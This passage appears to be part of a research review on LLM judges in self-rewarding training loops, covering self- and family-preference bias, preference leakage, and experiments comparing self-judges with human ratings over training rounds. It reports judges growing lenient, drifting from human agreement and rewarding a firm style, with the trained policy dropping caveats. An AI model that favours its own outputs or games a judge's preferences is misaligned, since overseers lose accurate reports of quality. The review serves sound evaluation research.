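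Song and colleagues measured the gap against known answers, using models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On school mathematics, very small models had almost no gap or a negative one. With some ways of asking for a verdict, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computing power used for pre-training. When they varied the judge and the policy separately, stronger judges widened the gap and stronger policies narrowed it, because a strong policy's errors are harder to spot. This supports the view that judging skill grows with general skill, though the growth came from pre-training, not from rounds of self-judging.

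The advantage depends on the task. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. A model that lacks a fact when answering also lacks it when judging. On small sudoku puzzles only the largest models benefited, but filtering raised one of them from 9% correct to 26%. Judging whether advice is safe could resemble trivia if the judge needs a fact it lacks, or sudoku if it only has to apply a rule to the text.

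On school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy had improved, but its judge could no longer pick out the better ones among its new answers. The answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge may fail to recognize correct but rare answers, so the policy settles on common wrong ones. Such a judge could still do well on a human reference set from before training, where the mistakes are easier to see.

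Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model what happens if judging improves along with answering. They assume that the gap between the two skills drives both upwards and that answering improves faster, so the gap closes exponentially. If judging does not improve, answering can improve only by the amount the gap closes. If judging improves half as fast as answering, answering improves by twice that amount. This formalises the argument for letting the judge learn. However, they measure both skills by the probability the model assigns to answers, using the answers it selects to measure judging. The measure can therefore improve without any change in agreement with people.

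A judge can favour both good answers and a particular style, and the loop then amplifies both preferences. Suppose the judge in the style example also approves good answers 1.2 times as often as bad ones in the same style, with its average approval still at 60% for S and 40% elsewhere, and that the policy reproduces both the quality and the style of the accepted answers. After five rounds, human approval has risen from 50% to 71%, and style S has spread to 65% of outputs, as in the style example. Raw agreement has risen from 54% to 56%, and bad answers make up 25% of those accepted, down from 45%. But the judge now passes 48% of the answers that people reject, up from 40%, so it is less reliable for a developer who uses it to catch the remaining bad answers.

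## Controlled tests: do models favour their own outputs?

A judge with a self-preference bias over-rewards the policy's own style, and repeated selection could amplify that style just as it amplified style S in the theoretical example. Researchers have looked for this bias mostly in single-round experiments, where a model judges its own answers alongside other models' answers and no training follows.

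These tests are difficult mainly because a model's own answers may deserve the higher score. If a judge picks its own answers over a much weaker model's in 80% of comparisons, but people would pick them in 90%, the judge is underrating its answers. Each experiment therefore needs a separate measure of quality. Most get it from other LLMs, and people check only a sample.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared opinions

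In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare summaries of news articles. The models could recognize their own summaries and tended to prefer them. According to *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs*, a later forum post, models showed this preference even where human judges saw no difference in quality, and models that were better at recognizing their own writing preferred it more strongly. That correlation suggests that recognition drives the preference, but a third factor, such as a distinctive style, could cause both.

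A judge may also favour its own outputs without recognising them, because their wording is probable to it. An LLM assigns a probability to every word it reads, and text whose words get high probabilities has low perplexity for that model. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for it, because the model wrote the text by choosing probable words. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, credit Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri with connecting self-preference to perplexity in 2024. If low perplexity is the cause, the judge should also favour text by other authors that resembles its own.

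A reader commenting on the paper by Panickssery and colleagues suggested a third mechanism. To grade an answer to a subjective question, a judge in effect answers the question itself and compares the two answers. Two copies of one model give the same answer more often than two different models do, so a judge will tend to mark its own answer as correct, even when it is wrong. Rewording the answer might stop the judge from recognising it and make it less familiar, but the judge would still agree with its content.

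### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare the judge's verdicts on its own answers with an outside verdict on the same answers. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival, and b the judge's bias towards itself. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and a gold judge) is

DBG = average over prompts of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

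where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in quality into a probability of winning. In practice, the score is the share of comparisons that the judge awards to itself minus the share that the gold judgment awards to it. The same bias produces a smaller score when the answers differ greatly in quality. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 points if the two answers are equally good, but only about 3 points if the judge's answer would win 92% of the time anyway.

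The gold judgment combines the verdicts of three LLMs (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Chen and colleagues compared it with human judgments on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The larger model won 66% of the pairs by the gold judgment and 63% by the human one. The two judgments agreed on 74 pairs (a kappa of about 0.43). The gold judgment is therefore more reliable for overall win rates than for individual pairs.

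Scores varied widely on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 before post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions) and 0.2 after it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own outputs in one pairing, judging that they won 52.3% of comparisons when the gold judgment gave them 54.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length, also favoured its own outputs, scoring 4.8.

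Chen and colleagues used 500 prompts from each dataset. If a judge disagrees with the gold judgment on a quarter of them, the DBG score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so scores of around 2 are hard to distinguish from zero. The very high scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. The small Qwen model's answers were compared with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which were usually better. In such comparisons, a judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time, so it gets a high DBG score even though it has no preference for its own answers.

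Part of the bias seems to depend on style. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Training two different models on the same data also reduced the bias in both.

### A regression on human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, rely on people much more heavily. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated each of the 5,364 answers on criteria such as helpfulness and correctness. The same nine models then served as judges. The researchers fitted this equation to the judges' scores:

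judge's score = constant + judge's general leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from another model in the judge's family) + adjustment for the criterion + error

The leniency term accounts for a judge's tendency to score every model generously. Without it, that generosity would look like self-preference in a plain comparison with human scores. β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, γ is the self-preference bias, and λ is the family preference. In one simulated case, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so if the judge's own answer and another model's both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40.

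In the real data, γ was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and close to zero for two older Claude models. It was negative for Llama 3 8B, which underrated its own answers, especially on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Most models showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries.

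The self-preference bias was small, comparable to the 0.02 difference in average score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. A bias of that size can reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. In a training loop with a pass mark, it would affect only answers very near the mark.

The estimates held up when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for answer length, removed the weakest models, or replaced the human scores with those of unrelated LLMs. However, the human scores are imprecise. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, but the average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, partly because nearly all ratings were high. If a model's scores reflect a real advantage in its own answers that people overlooked, the regression counts the difference as bias. The researchers also left out potentially harmful prompts, so safety-specific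 tests are needed to show whether models are lenient towards related models' harmful answers.

### Judges that never score their own answers

Awuni and colleagues isolated family preference by making sure that no judge saw its own output. They used two sizes of model from each of four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pairing of families on 194 prompts, in both display orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. If P(j, c) is the average support that judge family j gives to answers from family c, the family preference of f is

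P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other three judge families

This formula compares different judges' support for the same answers. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would mix bias with answer quality. Qwen wrote the strongest answers in the panel. The Qwen judge gave them 62.0% support and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a family preference of 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support across families gives 16 points, because it also counts the quality of Qwen's answers as bias. For Yi, which wrote the weakest answers, the same comparison shows almost no bias, even though its family preference was also 7.6 points.

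All four model families favoured their own outputs, by margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The average was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Across 72 other ways of running the analysis, the average ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

As a partial check, two annotators with graduate training in language processing compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on the better one, or on a tie, for 266. In a regression on the 248 of these with usable verdicts from every judge, adding the human label barely changed the same-family coefficient (0.38 compared with 0.37), so differences in quality that people could see didn't explain the preference. The panel matched the human consensus on only 57.1% of the 266 pairs, while always giving the most common label would have matched 42.1%. Most of the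 disagreement between these judges and people must have come from something other than family preference.

Some of the preference came from display order. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, and in 78.8% of those judged by Gemma. Awuni and colleagues counted these reversals as ties, which removes the effect of position but also dilutes any real preference. Among pairs with the same winner in both orders, the family preference was 21.1 points. They treat that figure only as a sensitivity check, because some judges contribute many more of these pairs than others.

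The experiment also supports the familiarity explanation. On average, the judges assigned about twice as high a probability to each word of an answer from a model in their own family as to each word of an unrelated model's answer. When the researchers added this difference to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. They warn that this does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because some common factor could make text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

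Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, applied a related method to image captions. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images and scored all the captions. The researchers standardized the average scores by judge and then by caption writer, to remove differences in leniency and quality. Every model scored its own captions higher than expected after this adjustment, and models in some families also favoured each other's captions. But the results are in standard deviations among the twelve judges, so they show how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds to a score. The measure also uses no human ratings, so it would not detect an error that the judges share.

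### Twenty models on answers of similar quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested the broadest set, 20 models on 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The researchers then defined

bias = share of these pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both display orders − the corresponding share for a chosen answer when both answers come from other models

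The bias was positive for eight models, negative for nine and close to zero for three. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest bias towards its own answers, at 30.7 points. It picked its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the chosen answer in other models' pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative bias, at −22.9 points. Its predecessor Claude 3.5 Sonnet had favoured itself in *Play Favorites*, so a developer can't assume that a new version of a judge has the same bias as the old one, or even a bias in the same direction.

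Models that judged quality well were not always neutral. Yang and colleagues also gave each model pairs of answers that differed greatly in quality, and 13 of the 20 models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, six favoured their own outputs by more than 8 points, four were biased against their own outputs by more than 8 points, and three fell within the 8-point limit.

The paired answers may not have been equally good. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between the scores of two paired answers. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs, most of them deliberately difficult cases.

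The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues intend. It is meant to cancel general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, but their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the chosen one, so a preference for length cannot raise the baseline. If the judge's own answers are long, that preference does raise the first term, and the result looks like self-preference. The difference between the two preferences may not matter much for a training loop, because either would lead this judge to select more long answers.

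Some of the near-zero results are also uninformative. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a bias of −0.1 points, but it consistently picked its own answer in only 0.7% of pairs, and it picked the chosen answer in other models' pairs just as rarely. Its verdicts depended almost entirely on display order, so they could not show whether it preferred any author.

### Bias or uncertainty?

A judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test for this possibility. They begin by splitting a judge's apparent self-preference into two parts:

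net bias = (share of comparisons it should lose × how often it picks itself in those) − (share it should win × how often it fails to pick itself in those)

Suppose a model's outputs should win 70% of the comparisons it judges. The model picks its own output in 90% of the comparisons it should win and 40% of those it should lose. It therefore wrongly picks its own output in 12% of all comparisons (0.30 × 0.40) and wrongly picks the other output in 7% (0.70 × 0.10), so the net bias is only 5 percentage points.

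Roytburg and colleagues studied comparisons in which the judge's own answer should lose. For each one, they replaced the judge's answer with a losing answer from another model and asked the judge again. They counted as self-preference only the extent to which the judge favoured its own losing answer more than the other model's. They applied this test to four earlier experimental designs, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

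The Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval show how far this changes the picture.

| Size of Qwen2.5 judge, in billions of parameters | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judge was guessing, which explains its very high DBG score. Larger judges were less likely to pick their own answer when it was worse, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes was specific to their own answers. Chen and colleagues' finding that self-preference shrinks with model size therefore partly reflects better judging. The evidence for the larger share is weaker than the evidence for the fall in errors, because LLM ratings determined which answers counted as worse and may have been too low for some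 of the stronger judges' answers.

Tests with verifiable answers avoid that problem. On a multiple-choice reading test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30% chance of beating a right one, versus about 36% for other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B also gave its own wrong answers a lower chance than other models', while Llama 4 Scout gave its own a chance 6.5 points higher. Awuni and colleagues note that a separate paper, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), found that some self-preference on tasks with verifiable answers is legitimate because the model's outputs are better.

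Guey (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, reports close to zero self-preference when four models handled their own genuine work under checkable instructions. However, the sample was too small to rule out effects below about 13 percentage points. The family preferences in Awuni and colleagues' main analysis were smaller than that, at 3.4 to 8.4 points, so the two findings are compatible.

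Results for Llama-3.1-8B depend heavily on the test design. Its instruction-tuned version had a self-preference of 0.2 points by the DBG score and −6.0 by Yang and colleagues' measure. In Roytburg and colleagues' test, it had an excess of 6.8 points on AlpacaEval and −7.6 on the reading test. These measures are not interchangeable, so a developer would need to measure the bias on the tasks and with the verdict format that the training loop will use.

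How to reduce these errors depends on their cause. If a judge favours its own answers because they are its own, an unrelated judge of equal ability should do better. If the judge can't tell right from wrong on difficult questions, such a replacement would make about as many mistakes, and only a more capable judge or human labels would help. Over-approval harms the training loop in both cases, because the model trains on the wrong answers the judge accepted.

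### Judges that share data or mistakes with the policy

Li, Sun and colleagues introduced the term "preference leakage" in 2025 for the bias that arises when the model that generates training data is related to the model that later judges the result. According to Kantamneni's summary of their finding in *Same-family LLM judge bias is real* (2026), a judge measurably favours a related model, whether the two are the same model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to the same family. A frozen judge in a self-judging loop is also related to every later policy, since each policy descends from the model that became the judge and has trained on answers the judge approved.

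Copies of one model can still share the same preferences when they are assigned different roles. Kantamneni set up four copies of Claude Opus to approve proposals, with one as chief architect and another as a critic looking for flaws, and assumed that the roles would make the panel diverse.

Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to prevent favouritism either. In 2025, Goel, Struber and colleagues developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure that compares the errors of different models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, LLM judges tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own. This fits the explanation based on shared opinions, since a judge that would have made the same mistake is less likely to detect it. CAPA does not yet cover free-text answers, which make up much of what a judge scores in a training loop.

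Whether a judge makes the same mistakes as the policy is therefore a more direct test of its independence than which company made it. A developer could measure how often this happens with a small set of questions that have known answers.

### Applying the results to a training loop

The experiments compare a model's answers with those of other models, but a self-judging loop often involves no other models. In the loop that Yuan and colleagues built, the model being trained writes all the candidate answers, so a self-preference that raised every score equally would not change which answers are paired as best and worst. It would matter if answers had to reach a set score to be kept, or if a developer mixed the model's answers with those of people or other models.

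Even a modest preference could build up in a mixed pool. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, judges gave their own family's answers 55.1% support on average, compared with 50% for a neutral judge. Suppose a pool starts with equal shares from two equally good models, one of them from the judge's family. If the judge compares random pairs and favours that model's answers at the same rate, and each new pool reproduces the mix of winners, the model's share would reach 63% after five rounds and 74% after ten. This calculation assumes that the preference stays constant, which a single-round experiment cannot test.

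A judge that favours predictable text could affect even a loop with only one model, because some of the policy's answers are more typical of it than others. The judge would select the typical answers, and training on them would make similar answers more probable in the next round. If the judge shares the policy's weights, those answers might also become more predictable to the judge, which would then favour them more strongly. Training could also make the judge more skilled and less biased. Single-round comparisons between different released models can't show which of these happens, because that depends on how the judge and its outputs change together over repeated rounds.

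## Training experiments that check the self-judge against human labels

Self-rewarding training is meant to improve both the model's answers and its judging in each round, according to *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). To find out whether the judge moves towards or away from human raters, researchers have to train for several rounds and compare the judge with people along the way. Three experiments come close to this. Each reused ratings that people had given to other people's writing before training began. None compared the judge's scores during training with human ratings of the same outputs.

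### Where the gain in agreement came from

Yuan and colleagues built their self-rewarding loop on Llama 2 70B and tested both the model's answers and its judging. To test the judging, they kept some Open Assistant prompts out of training, along with the answers that humans had written and ranked for them. At each stage, the model scored those answers, and the researchers compared its ranking with the human one.

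The experiment tested four versions of the model. The baseline was trained only on human-written prompts and answers. M1 was also trained on the 1,630 example gradings. M2 was M1 after one round of training on self-judged pairs, and M3 was M1 after two.

| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
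| Kendall's tau | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |
| Prompts with all answers in the human order | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked best ("5-best") | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

Pairwise accuracy rose by 16.6 points in total. Of those, 13.6 came before the first self-judged round, when the model trained on the example gradings. The researchers had kept only gradings that matched the human rankings, and they tested whether the model ranked other answers from the same dataset as humans had. The first gain therefore shows the model learning from human labels, while the self-judged rounds added 3.0 points.

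How much the self-judged rounds contributed depends on the statistic. Unlike pairwise accuracy, Spearman's rank correlation rose more during the two self-judged rounds (by 0.070) than when the model trained on the gradings (by 0.026). Pairwise accuracy is also hard to reconcile with Kendall's tau. For a judge that never gives equal scores, tau should be roughly double the pairwise accuracy, minus one. That would be 0.57 for M1, but the reported value is 0.253. Ties probably explain the difference, because scores out of 5 produce many of them, and one measure may skip tied pairs while another counts them against the judge.

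The 5-best measure fell from 44.3% to 43.2% in the last round. This measure matters most for a loop with a high pass mark, which would train on every answer that scored 5. Picking answers at random would find the human favourite about 35% of the time, since each prompt had 2.85 answers on average. M3 did better than that, but more than half of the answers it scored 5 were not the ones people liked best.

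The test set is also small, with 541 examples from only about 190 prompts. Comparisons within a prompt share answers, so they are not fully independent. An accuracy of 80% would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points with 541 independent comparisons, and 5.7 points if each prompt counted only once. The gain from M1 to M3 is somewhat easier to detect than these margins suggest, because both models graded the same answers. If exactly one of them was right on 10% of comparisons, the 3.0-point gain would have a margin of 2.7 points with 541 independent comparisons and 4.5 points with 190. The loop's contribution may be real, but this test is too small to establish it. M3 also beat M1 on all five measures, but this adds little evidence because all five come from the same gradings.

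Two side experiments show how much the judge depended on human choices. When the researchers gave the baseline another five-point grading instruction, its pairwise accuracy was 26.6% instead of 65.1%, and its correlation with the human ranking was negative. When they left out the example gradings, the model's scores typically converged on 4. Most answers then tied, so the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable training pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment.

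Yuan and colleagues suggest that the judge improved during the loop because the model got better at following instructions in general, including instructions to grade. The model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts also grew longer, from an average of 1,092 characters for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the later models in comparisons judged by GPT-4. A self-judge biased toward long answers could have caused the growth, but a test set of fixed human answers would not show whether the judge had come to favor length more than people do.

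### Whether the gain lasts

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a longer version of the same loop. The researchers objected that self-rewarding training teaches the model to answer but never directly to judge. They therefore added a meta-judge, the same model in a third role, to compare the judge's written gradings with one another. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained it on Yuan and colleagues' example gradings, and ran four rounds of this loop.

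1. The policy writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. The same model grades every answer 11 times, and the average counts.
3. To make training pairs for answering, the procedure picks the shortest of the answers with near-top scores and the longest of those with near-bottom scores. This is meant to stop answers from growing.
4. To make training pairs for judging, it takes the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The meta-judge sees the gradings of that answer two at a time, in both display orders, and says which is more accurate.
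5. Elo scores, the rating method of competitive chess, turn these comparisons into a ranking. The best and the worst grading form a pair.
6. Direct preference optimization trains the model on both kinds of pair. After the second round, the researchers used only the pairs for answering.

The training loop uses no human ratings after the initial gradings, so the meta-judge can only reinforce the model's own standard for a good grading. The researchers also ran the loop without the meta-judge but with the same length control, which amounts to repeating Yuan and colleagues' experiment on a smaller, newer model.

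They tested both judges on 190 Open Assistant prompts with 580 human-ranked answers. They also had each judge rank seven answers written by the original Llama model, then used GPT-4 to compare the judge's highest- and lowest-ranked answers.

| | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, meta-judge | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
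| Agreement with people, no meta-judge | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Spearman correlation with people, meta-judge | 0.321 | 0.210 | 0.382 | 0.329 | 0.326 |
| Spearman correlation with people, no meta-judge | 0.321 | 0.298 | 0.347 | 0.251 | 0.283 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, meta-judge | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| Agreement with GPT-4, no meta-judge | 61.7% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |

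The self-judge's agreement with human raters peaked in round 2. After four rounds, it had returned to its starting level in training with the meta-judge and fallen 1.7 points below that level in training without it. Over the same rounds, the policy trained with the meta-judge raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4, from 25.5% to 39.4%. So a policy's responses can keep improving by another model's ratings while its own judgments get no closer to those of people.

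Yuan and colleagues' M3 had been through two self-judged rounds, the point at which both of these loops peaked. If the later experiment had stopped there, it too would have shown a judge that improved with self-training. It is unknown whether the Llama 2 judge would have declined in a third round. The peak may also be noise. The test set yields roughly 600 pairs, so each agreement figure has a margin of error of about four points even if all pairs were independent, and the later decline from 66.6% to 63.0% is within that margin. The safer conclusion is that four rounds brought no lasting gain.

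The judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from round 2 to round 4, while its agreement with people fell. One possible reason is that its preferences were moving closer to GPT-4's and further from people's. Another is that it was getting better at ranking model-written text and worse at ranking human-written text, since the training loop included only model-written text. The researchers favour an explanation like the second, attributing the fall in human agreement to the difference between model-generated and human responses. Their data can't distinguish the two explanations, because the tests used different raters and different texts. Human rankings of the Llama answers would have settled the question. In the GPT-4 test, each judge also chose the pair of answers on which GPT-4 then checked it, so judges from different rounds were not tested on the same comparisons.

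The researchers had the judges from successive rounds score the same set of Llama answers, and the average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Because the answers were the same, the rise shows that the judge had become more lenient. The meta-judge caused this by favoring higher scores. When two gradings gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Its position bias also grew. When two gradings gave the same score, it picked the one shown first 48% of the time initially and 88% later.

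The judge scored answers most generously when its rank agreement with people was highest. If all scores rise together, the order of the answers stays the same until the scores bunch up near the top of the scale and no longer separate better answers from worse ones. The researchers report that this began to happen. A pass mark of 4.5 would have let many more answers through. It is unclear how many of those additional answers people would have rejected, because there are no human scores for them on the same scale.

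A judge trained without a policy may hold its gains for longer. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a model that judges answers about images and trains on its own judgments for four rounds. Its results on two judge benchmarks rose by 10% on average in the first round and by about 3% in each later one, although it improved slowly or erratically on some types of task. But no policy learned from its verdicts, so it never had to score answers that training had adapted to its weaknesses.

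### Accurate verdicts on fewer pairs

The third experiment, from Google DeepMind's *Consistency Is Not Validity*, has a far larger test set. It also shows how a judge can become much less useful without becoming less accurate in the usual sense.

The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. They used 156 dilemmas, each with two duties that a logic program had confirmed to be incompatible. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both display orders. An argument won a comparison only if the judge chose it both times. If the choice changed with the order (a presentation flip), training treated the pair as a tie. A statistical model converted the wins and ties into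 a strength score for each argument. Training then made stronger arguments more probable, with a penalty for longer answers. The judge shared its weights with the model being trained, so it changed with every training step.

To check the judge, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments from IBM-ArgQ-30k, a collection with crowdsourced quality ratings. The judge compared every pair in both orders, before and after training. The researchers call a pair resolved if the judge picks the same argument in both orders.

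| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a presentation flip | 29.9% | 38.5% |
| Pairs the judge called a tie | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| All unresolved pairs | 33.5% | 47.3% |
| Accuracy on the 6,433 pairs resolved both times | 82.4% | 82.2% |

On the pairs it resolved both before and after training, the judge chose the human favourite about as often each time. The change was −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.1, so any real decline on these pairs must be tiny. But these 6,433 pairs are fewer than half of the 15,000, and they are easy ones. Before training, the judge agreed with the human raters on 78.5% of all the pairs it could resolve.

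The published figures are enough to work out what happened to the remaining pairs. The judge resolved about 9,975 pairs before training. About 3,540 of those became unresolved, although the judge had been right on roughly 71% of them. About 1,470 other pairs became resolved. Before training, the judge gave a correct and stable verdict on 52% of all 15,000 pairs. After training, that share was at most 45%, assuming the judge was right about every newly resolved pair. If it was right about half of them, the share was 40%.

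The researchers used the larger Gemma-4 31B only as a frozen reference. Its accuracy on the pairs it resolved was 80.4%, just two points higher than the smaller judge's before training, but it left only 10.7% of pairs unresolved. It therefore gave a correct and stable verdict on about 72% of all pairs, 20 points more than the smaller judge. A developer who compared the two untrained judges by resolved accuracy alone would miss most of that difference.

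This training loop counts an unresolved pair as a tie, which gives the policy less to learn from but does not teach it anything wrong. If all 28 pairs were ties, the eight arguments would have equal strength and only the length penalty would separate them, so the policy would learn to write less. A loop that collected only one verdict per pair would be worse, because it could not detect verdicts that flip when the order of the answers is swapped, and it would train the policy on preferences that depended on which answer came first.

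The result also counts against the idea that a model gets better at judging because it gets better at following instructions in general. Training made the model more consistent as a policy, the role it was rewarded for. On ambiguous moral questions with two options, it changed its answer with the order of the options in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But the same weights became less consistent as the judge that assigned the rewards.

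This was a single training run, and the confidence intervals do not cover the variation between runs. The researchers also had no comparison run with a frozen judge, so they can't say whether a frozen judge would have led to a different policy.

### Human-written test items and the model's own outputs

Human-written test items are convenient because large collections already come with ratings. But in the self-judged rounds, the judge scores only the policy's outputs, and good agreement with human raters on human-written text may not carry over to those outputs.

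*Consistency Is Not Validity* offers evidence that a judge's accuracy on human-labelled arguments may not carry over to training. The judge gave an overall verdict and separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric, and dialectic (how far an argument helps to resolve the issue). On the human-written arguments, the untrained judge's overall verdict matched its rhetoric verdict most often (93.7% of decided pairs) and its logic verdict least often (82.4%). On the policy's own arguments during training, the overall reward followed dialectic most closely (rank correlation 0.94) and rhetoric least closely (0.53). The two comparisons use different statistics, but rhetoric moved from first to last. The judge's 82% accuracy against human labels was therefore measured when it was weighing different qualities from the ones it later rewarded.

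Those rewards favoured a firm tone. Among the language features the researchers tracked, words of obligation such as "must" and "should" earned the highest rewards. The policy used them increasingly often, and gave fewer caveats and fewer reasons introduced by "because". Its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4% on a test with an answer key, in which the model picks the moral of a fable from five options. No person rated the policy's arguments, so it is unknown whether the judge still agreed with human raters on them. People comparing the arguments might have preferred the same firm tone, in which case the judge would still have agreed with them, but both would have been rewarding style.

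Another part of the study shows how much the results depend on which model does the judging. The model being trained wrote replies to people seeking advice, and then both it and a larger, frozen 31B model from the same family judged whether each reply simply accepted the user's framing of the problem. The trained model flagged 7.5% of replies and the 31B model flagged 58.6%, with a kappa of only about 0.1 between them. Nearly every reply that the trained model flagged was also flagged by the 31B model, so the trained model mainly had a far higher threshold for finding fault. Both models flagged a larger share of replies as training went on. The study does not compare either model's judgments with human labels, so it cannot show which threshold is closer to that of human raters.

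A test on human-written text can also make a judge look worse than it is. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, the judge's growing agreement with GPT-4 might mean that it got better at ranking model-written answers. If so, the Open Assistant test showed it getting worse only on material that no longer mattered to the loop. Human ratings of model-written answers have a similar problem. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) points out that human annotations go out of date as models improve, since they describe the weaker answers of older models. In a self-judging loop, a fixed reference set may start to go out of date after the first update.

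Tasks with an answer key avoid this difficulty, because a program can label new outputs with almost no extra work. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* could therefore check its judge on 25,600 of the policy's own answers in each training run. For advice, essays or moral arguments, people have to provide the labels.

### Fresh human ratings in every round

No published study of a self-judging training loop seems to have collected human ratings of each round's new outputs and compared those ratings with the self-judge's verdicts. Some experiments have included most of these elements.

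Yuan and colleagues compared answers from every version of their policy (M1, M2 and M3) with the baseline's on 50 prompts. Three of the researchers voted on each pair without knowing which model had written which answer. The later models won by larger margins, in line with GPT-4's verdicts. This is evidence that the answers improved, though the raters were the researchers themselves. They did not report how the self-judge scored the same pairs. Those scores would have shown how often it agreed with humans on the policy's actual outputs in each round. With 50 pairs, an agreement rate of 70% would have had a margin of error of about 13 points, so the comparison could have revealed a collapse in agreement but not a gradual drift.

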